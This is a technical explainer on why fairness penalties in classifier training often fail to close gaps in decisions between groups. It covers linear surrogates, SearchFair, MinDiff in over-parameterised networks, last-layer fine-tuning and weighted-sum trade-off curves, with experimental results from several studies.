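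A flexible model can raise one person's score and leave most others unchanged. A linear model can rarely do this, because changing a weight changes the score of everyone with that feature. Ordinary regularisation, such as an L2 term, discourages such isolated changes.

Lohaus and colleagues saw this when they trained a classifier on 1,000 records from Adult. The classifier scores people by their similarity to training examples, and with a Gaussian kernel it can draw very irregular boundaries. They varied the fairness tolerance τ and the strength of the L2 term, which is meant to prevent overfitting. When the L2 term was weak, tightening τ had no effect on the gap. It helped only once the L2 term was strong enough to keep the model simple, so the strength of the L2 term affected fairness more than τ did.

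In a larger test on 10,000 Adult records, the constraint with τ = 0 reduced the linear measure on test data from 0.52 to 0.02, but the gap only fell from 0.21 to 0.20. Flexibility doesn't fully explain this, because a linear model had a similar result on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to predict smiling and S is sex. The linear measure fell from 0.51 to 0.02, and the gap only from 0.25 to 0.21.

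Extreme scores occur in simple models too. Yao and colleagues fitted logistic regression to three datasets and counted the people whose scores were unusually far from the decision boundary. These people made up 7.6% of Adult, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of a bank marketing dataset, and the model gave almost all of them the positive prediction. A few such people can dominate a group's average, which also makes the linear penalty unstable from one sample to the next.

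Lohaus and colleagues put the linear constraint at a disadvantage by selecting the regularisation strength and kernel width that gave the best accuracy, which tended to produce complex models. When they instead chose the fairest setting among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the linear constraint matched the fairest methods on most datasets. It still failed with the linear model on CelebA, and on Adult when the goal was equality of opportunity. They object that this procedure makes it impossible to tell whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness, though that may not matter much to an engineer who only wants a small gap.

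### Two attempts at a closer fit

Zafar and colleagues' second method replaces the step with min(0, t), which is zero for everyone above the threshold. Raising an approved person's score to 41 therefore no longer changes the group's average, but lowering a rejected person's score still can. In the example with 100 people per group, the averages of min(0, t) are −0.4 in group A and −0.6 in group B. Lowering one rejected person's score in group A from −1 to −21 makes the averages equal without changing any decision. The difference between the two averages is also no longer convex, so the optimiser may settle on a poor solution.

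Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) wanted both convexity and a guarantee. They rewrite the signed gap as

approval rate in A + rejection rate in B − 1

and bound it from both sides. Replacing each step with the hinge, max(0, 1 + t), gives an upper estimate of the gap. Replacing each step with min(1, t), which is never above it, gives a lower estimate. (For rejections, t becomes −t.) Capping the upper estimate and setting a floor under the lower one are both convex constraints. If the estimates lie between −τ and τ, so does the true gap.

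The two estimates are too far apart to both be close to zero. Let m be the average score in group A minus the average in group B. The upper estimate is at least 1 + m, because max(0, 1 + t) is at least 1 + t. The lower estimate is at most m − 1, because min(1, t) is at most t. Keeping both within τ of zero therefore requires m ≤ τ − 1 and m ≥ 1 − τ, which is impossible for any τ below 1. Since no gap can exceed 1, every model already meets any tolerance that the estimates can satisfy.

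Wu and colleagues convert τ into looser limits on the estimates. These limits depend on the surrogates and on the most extreme gaps the model class can produce. The method still failed on Lohaus and colleagues' artificial data, where no classifier satisfied the constraints for any symmetric tolerance up to 1.13.

### SearchFair: checking decisions during the search

A signed penalty keeps pushing a model past parity as its weight grows, which is normally a defect. Lohaus and colleagues turn it to use in a method called SearchFair, which minimises

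prediction loss + λ × signed surrogate + β × L2 term

At λ = 0 the model favours one group, and at a high enough λ it favours the other. If the gap between them changes continuously with λ, it must be zero at some value in between.

The continuity theorem supplies that condition in two steps. First, the L2 term makes the objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at no less than some minimum rate in every direction. The objective therefore has a single minimum, and changing λ by a small amount δ moves the fitted model by at most a constant times √δ. Second, if almost nobody's score lies exactly on the threshold, moving the model slightly changes few decisions, so the gap changes little.

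SearchFair then searches for λ by bisection. It trains one model at λ = 0 and another at λ = 1, and checks that their gaps in actual decisions have opposite signs. It trains a third at λ = 0.5, keeps the half of the range in which the sign changes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. Any convex surrogate works as long as the models at the two ends favour different groups. SearchFair uses Wu and colleagues' upper or lower estimate, whichever opposes the initial gap.

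The theorem concerns the whole population, assumes that the features have probability densities, and does not address accuracy. All 38 CelebA features are yes-or-no, so everyone with the same combination of answers crosses the threshold together, and the gap can jump from one side of zero to the other. The search also measures the gap on a finite sample rather than the whole population.

These are the average demographic parity gaps and errors over ten runs with the flexible classifier. Each cell gives the gap, then the error:

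| Dataset | No constraint | Linear constraint | SearchFair | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.01, 0.17 | 0, 0.48 |
| Dutch census | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.23 | 0, 0.48 |
| COMPAS | 0.20, 0.32 | 0.12, 0.35 | 0.07, 0.40 | 0, 0.46 |
| Adult | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.01, 0.24 | 0, 0.24 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67, 0.14 | 0.45, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.32 | 0, 0.34 |

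On CelebA and the Dutch census, SearchFair nearly closes the gap but adds two to four percentage points of error. On Adult it does no better than predicting a low income for everyone, and on Communities and Crime it is also close to a constant prediction. On a sixth dataset, German Credit, the initial gap was only 0.05 and no method noticeably reduced it.

For a linear model on CelebA, the linear measure was a poor guide to the gap. Training with the linear constraint gave a measure of 0.02 but a gap of 0.21, while SearchFair gave a measure of 0.42 but a gap of only 0.02.

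Cotter and colleagues' method, which also uses the decisions themselves to adjust training, was about as fair as SearchFair on most of the datasets. Unlike the linear constraint, both methods measure the gap in decisions during training.

### Surrogates closer to the step

Another remedy is to keep the penalty and improve the surrogate. Yao and colleagues use the sigmoid with an adjustable steepness w, which cannot exceed 1 however extreme a score is. They also prove a guarantee, but the published bound is too small. Suppose the surrogate is within γ of the step for every person. Each group's average can then be off by at most γ, so if the surrogate gap is at most ε,

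true gap ≤ ε + 2γ

The paper's limit on the true gap, ε/2 + γ, cannot be right. A model that approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B has a true gap of 1. If the surrogate is off by γ for each person, the surrogate gap ε is 1 − 2γ, and the formula gives a limit of 0.5, which is below the true gap.

With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the corrected limit is 0.11. The condition is demanding because everyone must be at least 2.9/w from the threshold. A larger w reduces this distance but, as usual, makes the gradient smaller far from the threshold. In tests with linear classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, the adjustable sigmoid gave smaller gaps than the unbounded linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates, and its results varied less between runs.

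Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, propose a surrogate based on the hyperbolic tangent:

φ(t) = tanh(c × max(0, t))

The surrogate φ(t) is exactly 0 for everyone below the threshold and rises towards 1 above it. With c = 3, a person 1 unit above the threshold counts as 0.995 of an approval, while a person 0.1 above counts as only 0.29. As c goes to infinity, φ(t) converges to the step function at every t, but the team still recommends small values of c because larger ones degrade the gradient. On a two-dimensional artificial dataset, the team mapped each surrogate over all slopes and intercepts of a linear classifier. The map for φ resembled the map of the true gap far more closely than the maps for the linear surrogate or min(0, t) did.

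The formula's gradient is zero for everyone below the threshold, so the penalty can lower the scores of approved people but cannot raise those of rejected people. The formula also counts a narrow approval as less than one full approval. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 people in group A, all with scores of 0.27, and 40 of 100 in group B, all with high scores. With c = 3, the formula estimates an approval rate of about 0.40 for both groups, so the penalty is close to zero even though the actual rates differ by 0.20.

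Padh and colleagues report that their method loses significantly less accuracy than existing ones on public datasets. The method combines the surrogate with a training algorithm that looks for steps to improve several objectives at once, so the surrogate may account for only part of the benefit.

### Strong convex formulations

*Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) starts with an exact formulation, which gives each person a variable z, equal to 1 if their score is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and computes the gap in approval rates from these variables. This problem is hard to solve because z must be a whole number. The usual shortcut lets z take any value from 0 to 1, but the solver can then set every z to 1/2. Both computed approval rates become 1/2, and the solver can return the ordinary unfair model unchanged. The paper shows that the linear surrogate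 and Wu and colleagues' bounds are closely related to this weak formulation.

The stronger version increases the prediction loss when z is fractional. To count someone as half approved, the solver has to split their score into two values, one at or below the threshold and one at or above it, that average to the original score. The loss is then the average of the losses at those two values. Take a person who would repay and has a score of 2. The logistic loss is 0.13 if z = 1. If z = 1/2, the split with the lowest loss is 0 and 4, with losses of 0.69 and 0.02, so the loss rises to 0.36. Fractional values can no longer mask a disparity without increasing the loss, but the model can still understate one because the formulation is exact only for a single person or a single feature.

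Surrogates that match the true gap more closely have a different problem. Deza and colleagues found that models trained with one threshold tended to give many people scores almost exactly at that threshold. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and training lowers the scores of 20 approved people in group A to just below the threshold. The gap in the training data is then zero. But among new applicants, small differences in features might put half of the people like those 20 back above the threshold, and the gap would return to 0.10. Cruder surrogates partly avoid this because they reward distance from the threshold, but this also lets extreme scores distort them.

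To fix this, the team penalises the gap at several thresholds, even if only one matters. In a test with 1,000 CelebA images, half of them for training, they spread up to 15 thresholds between −3 and 3. The exact method gave the best trade-off on the training data. On the test data, the convex version with 15 thresholds did about as well and reached smaller gaps than the linear surrogate or Wu and colleagues' bounds could. Each convex method still had a limit below which it could not reduce the gap.

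### How far the objection reaches distribution matching

Penalising the gap at many thresholds is close to what MinDiff does, which is to penalise the distance between whole score distributions. If that distance is exactly zero, approval rates match at every threshold, so neither a shifted intercept nor a few extreme scores can hide a disparity.

Training rarely brings the distance to exactly zero, though, and a small distance guarantees much less. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.501 and everyone in group B scores 0.499. The Wasserstein distance is 0.002, and MinDiff's penalty with a Gaussian kernel of length 0.1 is 0.0008. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the model approves all of group A and none of group B. The intercept problem also applies here, because adding a constant to every score changes neither distance but can move the gap in approval rates from 1 to 0.

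Only the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap at any threshold, limits the gap at a given threshold directly. For the Wasserstein distance W, a limit requires an assumption about how tightly scores can cluster. Suppose that one group's scores have a density of at most D, so that no interval of width 0.01 contains more than 0.01 × D of the group. If the gap is g at some threshold, it can shrink in one direction by at most D per unit of score. The area between the two cumulative curves, which is W, must then be at least g²/(2D), and so

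g ≤ √(2DW)

With D = 2 and a distance of W = 0.01, the gap could still be as large as 0.20. Halving that limit requires a W one quarter as large. If a model's scores are concentrated at the threshold, D is very large and the limit is useless.

Extreme scores are less of a problem for MinDiff when it compares probabilities, because changing one person's score in a group of 100 can shift the group's average by at most 0.01. A model that memorises its training data can also have a low penalty and still make unequal decisions, because a distance near zero on the training set may not carry over to new people. Prost and colleagues reduced the false positive gap on Adult to below 0.01, which shows that matching distributions can close a gap in decisions. They established this by measuring the decisions, and the size of the penalty alone would not have shown it.

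## Why do penalties fail in large networks and with few group labels?

Training can only reduce a gap that exists in the training data. An over-parameterised network, one large enough to fit every training label, makes no errors on that data for any group. A penalty on error rates then falls to zero, even if the network still makes more errors for one group on new data. Smaller models can have a similar problem when only a few training examples carry group labels, because fitting those few is enough to remove the penalty.

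### How a perfect fit removes the penalty

Take two invented lending models, both trained with a penalty on the gap in false negative rates:

| | Small model, training data | Small model, new applicants | Large network, training data | Large network, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, group A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate, group B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
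| Gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

A small model cannot fit everyone in the training data, and the penalty influences which people it gets wrong. Raising the penalty strength λ might, for example, shift weight away from a feature that works well only in group A.

The large network can reduce the prediction loss and the penalty together. Early in training it wrongly refuses more people in group B, so the penalty is positive and has some effect. But the prediction loss pushes the score of every applicant who repaid towards 1, whichever group they belong to. Once those scores are all close to 1, applicants who repaid have nearly the same average score and distribution of scores in both groups. A penalty on soft rates or on MMD is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a larger λ has little effect.

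The network can do all of this without learning what creditworthy people in group B have in common. If group B is small, the network can memorise each member individually, but the memorised details don't help it assess new applicants.

### Why demographic parity is different

A network that fits every training label predicts positives in each group at the same rate as they occur in that group's labels. On Adult, its demographic parity gap on the training data would therefore equal the 0.19 gap in the labels. The penalty stays positive and conflicts with the prediction loss until the network fits the labels less closely. If both groups had the same rate of positive labels, a perfect fit would also satisfy demographic parity, and this penalty would be zero too.

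The penalty can overfit even if it stays active. A flexible network can reach parity on the training data by changing its decisions about people it has memorised, and those changes may not carry over to anyone else.

### Chest X-rays

Most early tests of fairness penalties used linear models or networks with one or two hidden layers. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested them on DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, to detect five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. They measured the gap between men and women as the difference in AUC,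 averaged over the five conditions.

The team tested three penalties:

- The equal-loss penalty is the absolute difference between the two groups' average prediction losses.
- The equalised-odds penalty adds up the differences in soft false positives and soft false negatives.
- The disparate-impact penalty uses the ratio of the groups' average predicted probabilities, so it targets demographic parity.

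They first computed each penalty on the training data. They then tried computing it on the validation set, which the prediction loss did not use, hoping the network would still make errors there for the penalty to act on.

| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
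| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss, on validation data | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds, on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact, on validation data | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Only the equal-loss penalty on training data reduced the test gap, but it also widened differences between age groups. All three held-out penalties increased the test gap. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the penalty on the validation data. This is possible, since examples used in a penalty are in effect training examples. But the AUC gap on the validation data did not fall either, which better fits their other explanation, that these penalties are poor proxies for a gap in AUC.

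The equalised-odds penalty is an imprecise measure even of equalised odds. Its formula divides each group's errors by the size of the whole group, not by the number of people with the relevant label. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a condition, and the model misses 20% of cases in both. The formula gives 0.12 and 0.08, so the penalty is 0.04 even though the error rates match. The penalty still falls to zero when the network fits every label.

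The increases in the test gap are weaker evidence than they look because the test set has only 234 X-rays. If 20 to 40 of the roughly 117 images for each sex show a given condition, and the AUC is about 0.8, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.05 to 0.07. Comparing models on the same images cancels some of this noise, but a change from 0.047 to 0.076 could still be chance. The validation set, with about 45,000 X-rays, is much more reliable. Its gap was already below 0.01 without a penalty, and the penalties on training data barely changed it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that penalties did not help than that they did harm.

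The team found a similar pattern in face recognition, where the baseline models identified men more accurately than women. An equal-loss penalty narrowed the gap on the training set but greatly reduced accuracy, and it hardly changed the gap on the test set, which contained only new people. In another test, the team trained the network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. The gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people outside that set.

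### MinDiff in networks of different sizes

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested the mechanism more directly by varying network size. On two image datasets, they applied MinDiff with the MMD penalty to positive examples to equalise false negative rates.

The task in Waterbirds, a set of artificial images, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and S is the background. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and S was sex. About 15% of the people are blond and only 6% of those are men, so blond men make up about 1% of the images.

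For each dataset, the team first found the width at which a network begins to fit the training data perfectly. On CelebA, where width means the number of channels in the first block of layers, this was 11. On Waterbirds, where the team trained only a logistic regression on top of fixed image features, it was 400 features. Below 400, a higher λ reduced the Waterbirds gap substantially with little loss of accuracy. Above 400, it changed neither the gap nor the error. The CelebA results, averaged over ten runs and in percentage points, were:

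| Width | Error, no MinDiff | Gap, no MinDiff | Error, λ = 1.5 | Gap, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 48.8 | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 47.4 | 5.5 | 43.1 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 44.8 | 5.5 | 42.4 |
| 19 | 5.4 | 44.0 | 5.5 | 41.3 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 42.5 | 5.4 | 41.6 |

MinDiff cut the false negative gap by almost 12 points at width 5, but changed it by less than one point at width 64, well within the margin of error. This is because a large network can fit the training data perfectly, which leaves no training gap for the penalty to reduce. In an over-parameterised network, the prediction loss and the false negative gap on the training data both reached zero about 20,000 steps into a 48,000-step run. In a small network, the training gap stayed positive throughout.

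The change with size is more gradual than this explanation suggests. MinDiff was losing its effect at widths 7 and 9, where the network still could not fit all the training data. The penalty also had some effect in the largest network, where it raised the error from 5.0% to 5.4%. It probably acts before the network has fitted the data, but with too little lasting effect to narrow the gap. Even at width 5, the model with MinDiff missed blond men far more often than blond women.

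### Keeping the training loss above zero

If the penalty fails because the network fits the data too well, limiting the fit should make the penalty effective again. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with three common methods for limiting the fit.

*Weight decay* adds an L2 term, like the one in the prejudice remover, and this makes it harder for the network to push every score to 0 or 1.

*Early stopping* ends training once the loss on validation data has risen for some time, which usually happens before the network has memorised the training set.

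*Flooding* prevents the prediction loss from settling below a chosen level b, by replacing it with

flooded loss = |prediction loss − b| + b

With b = 0.1, a prediction loss of 0.25 is unchanged, but a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. When the prediction loss is below b, reducing it further increases the flooded loss, so gradient descent pushes the prediction loss back up. The prediction loss stays around 0.1, so some training examples keep imperfect scores and MinDiff still has a difference to reduce.

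To compare the methods on one number, the team gave each group its own threshold after training. They chose the thresholds that minimised error while keeping the false negative gap within 10 points, and called the resulting test error the fairness-constrained error. It was, in percent, on CelebA:

| Method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
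| With weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| With weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| With early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| With flooding, b = 0.05 | 6.28 | 6.30 | 5.49 |
| With flooding, b = 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

At width 64, adding flooding to MinDiff lowered the error from 6.07% to 4.67%, and early stopping did almost as well. With this added regularisation, the largest network had the lowest error of all, whereas MinDiff alone had been slightly worse than no MinDiff at every width. But every regulariser in this comparison was used together with MinDiff, so the improvement could come from the regulariser itself or from the combination. The group thresholds also close part of the gap.

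Early stopping worked at width 64 when the team monitored only the prediction loss, but the error was 6.80% when they monitored the total loss, which includes MinDiff. This may be because an untrained network guesses at random and so has a small gap, which means the penalty can rise early in training and trigger the stop too soon. Smaller batches, which also limit overfitting, helped only in networks close to the width at which they begin to fit the training data perfectly.

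No remedy was best on both datasets. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well and flooding helped only a little. Veldanda and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the dataset and the size of the model, but they do not establish why. Part of the reason is probably how strongly each remedy was applied. On CelebA, a weight decay of 0.001 helped at width 64 and did nothing at width 19, while 0.1 helped at width 19 but not at width 64, and made the largest network worse. They tried only two flood levels, and a level that suits one dataset may not suit another.

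Flooding also controls only the average loss. An average of 0.1 can mean slight uncertainty about everyone or large errors on a few people, and MinDiff has much to correct only if the remaining loss differs between the groups. The models also differed, with weight decay acting on a single trained layer for Waterbirds and on a whole network for CelebA.

### When few examples carry group labels

When only a small part of the training data has group labels, the penalty can overfit that part.

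Ţifrea and colleagues tested this on Adult, using MinDiff to reduce the gap in false positive rates between men and women. Their network had three layers of 128 units. The prediction loss used all the training data, while the penalty used as little as 0.1% of it. With plenty of group labels, the gap was small on both training and test data. With group labels for only 0.1% of the training data, the gap quickly vanished on the labelled training examples but kept growing on the test data as training continued.

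The Adult dataset has about 49,000 records, so 0.1% of the training data is fewer than 50 people. A penalty on false positives uses only the people with low incomes, of whom perhaps a dozen would be women. Most low-income women get the correct prediction, so a sample of twelve may contain no false positives. If there are a few, the network can correct them individually without changing its predictions for anyone else.

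Early stopping helps less when group labels are scarce than it does with an over-parameterised network. The penalty starts to overfit long before the prediction loss has finished improving, so any single stopping point either allows that overfitting or ends training before the predictions are as good as they could be. Even with the best stopping point, MinDiff with 0.1% of the group labels did no better than a crude alternative that takes an ordinary model and replaces its prediction with the favourable one for a random share of people. With full group labels, MinDiff had easily beaten this alternative. A correction trained separately on top of a finished model had a much lower error at the same gap between groups.

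The number of group labels needed is uncertain. Ţifrea and colleagues note that an earlier test of FERMI with group labels on 10% of the data showed no such collapse, and they suspect that 10% was still enough.

Overfitting also affects penalties for demographic parity, which do not fall to zero when a network fits every label. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on between 250 and 2,500 records from COMPAS and compared the gap in average predictions between groups on training and test data. Every method they tried had a larger gap on the test data, especially with few records. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the training and test gaps, and others made it up to twice as large as without a penalty.

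The team also derived upper limits on the difference. For demographic parity, the limit is proportional to

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in each group in a sample. With 500 people in each group this is 0.004. With 900 and 100 it is 0.011, almost three times as large, so adding people to the larger group does little good. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and label. On CelebA that would be the blond men, about 1% of the data.

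This led Laakom and colleagues to a simple remedy, which is to draw half of each batch from each group. The test gaps between men and women on COMPAS were:

| Penalty | 250 records | 250, balanced batches | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average predictions | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

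Balancing helped in every case, but the gain reached the order of magnitude the team describes for only two of the three penalties, and only with more data. Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should decline as data is added, yet without balancing the gap under HSIC was about the same with 2,500 records as with 250. Balanced batches also give a more accurate estimate of the penalty at each step, which may matter just as much.

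### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Another approach is to keep the large network but apply the penalty to a small part of it. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) do this in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They first train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into a decision. They then train a new last layer with a fairness penalty, on a small dataset in which every combination of group and label is equally common.

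The last layer of ResNet-18, the image network used in the experiments, has only about a thousand weights. The balanced CelebA dataset had 6,276 images, 1,569 from each combination of sex and hair colour. A layer that small can hardly memorise that many images, so some errors remain and the penalty stays active.

The method works only if the frozen features already contain the information needed for the decision. To check this, the team cut the hair out of CelebA photographs and placed it on a grey background. The original network had correctly classified only 27% of the worst-served group in ordinary photographs. With a new last layer trained on 428 of the hair images, it correctly classified 86% of the worst-served group in the remaining hair images. The network had evidently learned to detect hair colour, but its original last layer used that information poorly.

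The table gives the CelebA results with an equalised-odds penalty, averaged over twenty runs. The gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one in false positive rate and the other in true positive rate.

| What the team trained | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 |
| Last layer, no penalty, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 |
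| Last layer, no penalty, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 |
| Last layer, with penalty, unbalanced data | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 |
| Last layer, with penalty, balanced data | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 |

The top row is the clearest case of the vanishing penalty, with no gap in training and a gap of almost 50 points on new images. Retraining the last layer with both balanced data and the penalty reduced the test gap to 11 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. Balanced data alone reduced the gap to 21 points, so much of the improvement did not require the penalty.

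Balancing mattered even more on UTKFace, where the task was to predict whether a person is over 35 and S was again sex. The gap was 0.141 with the whole network and 0.140 when Mao and colleagues trained the last layer on unbalanced data with a penalty. Using balanced data with the penalty reduced the gap to 0.026, and accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.781.

### Pretrained networks in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now often start from a pretrained network and adapt it. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, tested penalties in this setting. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it to recognise melanoma in skin images, and then fine-tuned it briefly on held-out images to reduce bias. The test images came from other collections, which is a harder test than new images from the same source. Each cell gives the equalised-odds gap, then the AUC:

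| Test collection and S | Before fine-tuning | Penalty, all layers | Penalty, last layer | SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.159, 0.586 | 0.131, 0.589 | 0.113, 0.571 | 0.096, 0.668 |
| DDI, skin tone | 0.113, 0.601 | 0.126, 0.587 | 0.088, 0.590 | 0.064, 0.625 |
| Atlas, sex | 0.031, 0.788 | 0.041, 0.780 | 0.024, 0.774 | 0.010, 0.789 |
| PAD, sex | 0.036, 0.717 | 0.036, 0.703 | 0.031, 0.701 | 0.031, 0.728 |

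Fine-tuning all layers with a penalty narrowed the gap on one collection, widened it on two and left it unchanged on the fourth. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave both a smaller gap and a lower AUC on all four. These results agree with the older findings, but many of the differences are within the variation between runs, and an AUC near 0.6 is not much better than guessing.

SWiFT, the team's own method, keeps the penalty but limits what it can change. It estimates how much each weight contributes to the bias and to correct prediction, then makes larger updates to those that contribute mainly to the bias. Afterwards it resets part of the last layer and retrains it. On these collections it had small gaps and the highest AUC, which suggests that an error penalty can work in a large network if training controls how much it changes each weight.

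Ordinary penalties do better in a broader benchmark. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared methods on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately for every dataset and using over 10,000 A100 GPU-hours. One method, GapReg, directly penalises the disparity between groups. In the table, a higher equalised-odds score means more equal error rates. Performance is AUC for the two skin datasets (HAM10000 and Fitz17k) and accuracy for the others.

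| Dataset | Score, no penalty | Score, GapReg | Performance, no penalty | Performance, GapReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9 | 93.9 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| UTKFace | 97.6 | 98.1 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| FairFace | 96.2 | 96.2 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| Facet | 96.5 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| HAM10000 | 86.8 | 98.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |
| Fitz17k | 94.9 | 95.5 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds | 66.5 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 86.5 |

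On new images, the penalty improved the score on six of the seven datasets, but performance also fell on six. The older result therefore does not hold for all deep networks. Careful tuning may have helped, because choosing among many trained models by their validation results can exclude those that overfit most. The tasks may also have been easier. On CelebA, the networks predicted wavy hair, which leaves no group with as few positive examples as blond hair does.

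Tan and colleagues still conclude that most fairness methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training when accuracy is also considered. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique with no fairness term, raised performance on all seven datasets and the equalised-odds score on four. This makes individual images harder to memorise, so the result is consistent with overfitting causing part of the gap. The team also warns against relying on Waterbirds, because many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there but rarely did so on datasets with real demographic groups.

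Engineers cannot add a penalty when they apply some newer models to a new task, because the task involves no further training. A tabular foundation model, for example, is pretrained on many tables, then receives a new table with some labelled rows and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without changing its weights. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore moves the fairness objective into the training of the foundation model.

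## Why does varying the penalty weight often give a poor trade-off curve?

Varying the penalty weight λ often produces a trade-off curve with long empty stretches, clusters of almost identical models, and points that another run beats on both measures. Some of the empty stretches occur because a model can be a worthwhile compromise between error and gap without minimising any weighted sum of the two. The other faults mostly come from imperfect training, random variation between runs and the way researchers choose which points to plot.

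### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a bank can choose among three classifiers. The last three columns give error + λ × gap:

| Classifier | Error | Gap | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.45 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.24 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

None of A, B and C dominates another, since a smaller gap always comes with a larger error. Yet B never has the lowest total, because it beats A only when λ is above 0.6 and beats C only when λ is below 0.3. A sweep therefore selects A up to λ = 0.45 and C beyond it. A finer grid of weights does not help, because the selection switches directly from A to C at that value.

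On a plot of error against gap, all pairs with the same total loss lie on a straight line whose slope is set by λ. Minimising the total means sliding this line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching an achievable point. B lies above the line that joins A and C, so the last point touched is A or C, whatever the slope. Wei and Niethammer (2020) state in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that minimising a weighted sum can find only points on the convex hull of the front. It therefore misses any part that curves inwards, as the front does at B. They add that almost all fairness methods that act during training minimise such a sum.

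The result also depends on the shape of the penalty. If the bank squares the gap, the totals become 0.15 + 0.04λ for A, 0.21 + 0.01λ for B and 0.24 for C. A is best when λ is below 2, B when it is between 2 and 3, and C when it is above 3. Pairs with the same total now lie on a curve, which can reach into the dent where B sits. MinDiff's penalty with a wide kernel behaves roughly like a squared gap.

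A squared penalty, however, has little effect once the gap is small. On the line from A to C, each 0.01 reduction in the gap adds 0.0045 to the error. At that rate, training with a squared penalty stops at a gap of 0.45/(2λ), which is still 0.0225 at λ = 10. A penalty on the unsquared gap would close the gap completely at any λ above 0.45.

### What a lottery changes

The bank could also toss a coin for each applicant to choose between A and C. The expected error is the average of the two errors, 0.195. Each group's approval rate is also an average, so the gap is 0.10. This lottery has the same gap as B and a lower error. The bank can reach every point on the line between A and C by changing the odds.

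The same argument works for any two models, so a front that includes lotteries cannot curve inwards. It holds for demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalised odds, because the rates in those criteria average in the same way. It does not hold for precision, which divides by the number of approvals. A lottery can do better than the straight line. If one model favours men by 0.10 and another favours women by 0.10, choosing between them with equal probability gives a gap of zero.

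B is therefore useful only if the bank insists on a deterministic rule. It may have good reason to, since under a lottery it could approve one applicant and refuse another with exactly the same record. A bank that accepts lotteries loses nothing by missing B, but it has to construct the mixtures of A and C itself. The sweep still returns only A and C, because every mixture of them has the same total loss at λ = 0.45.

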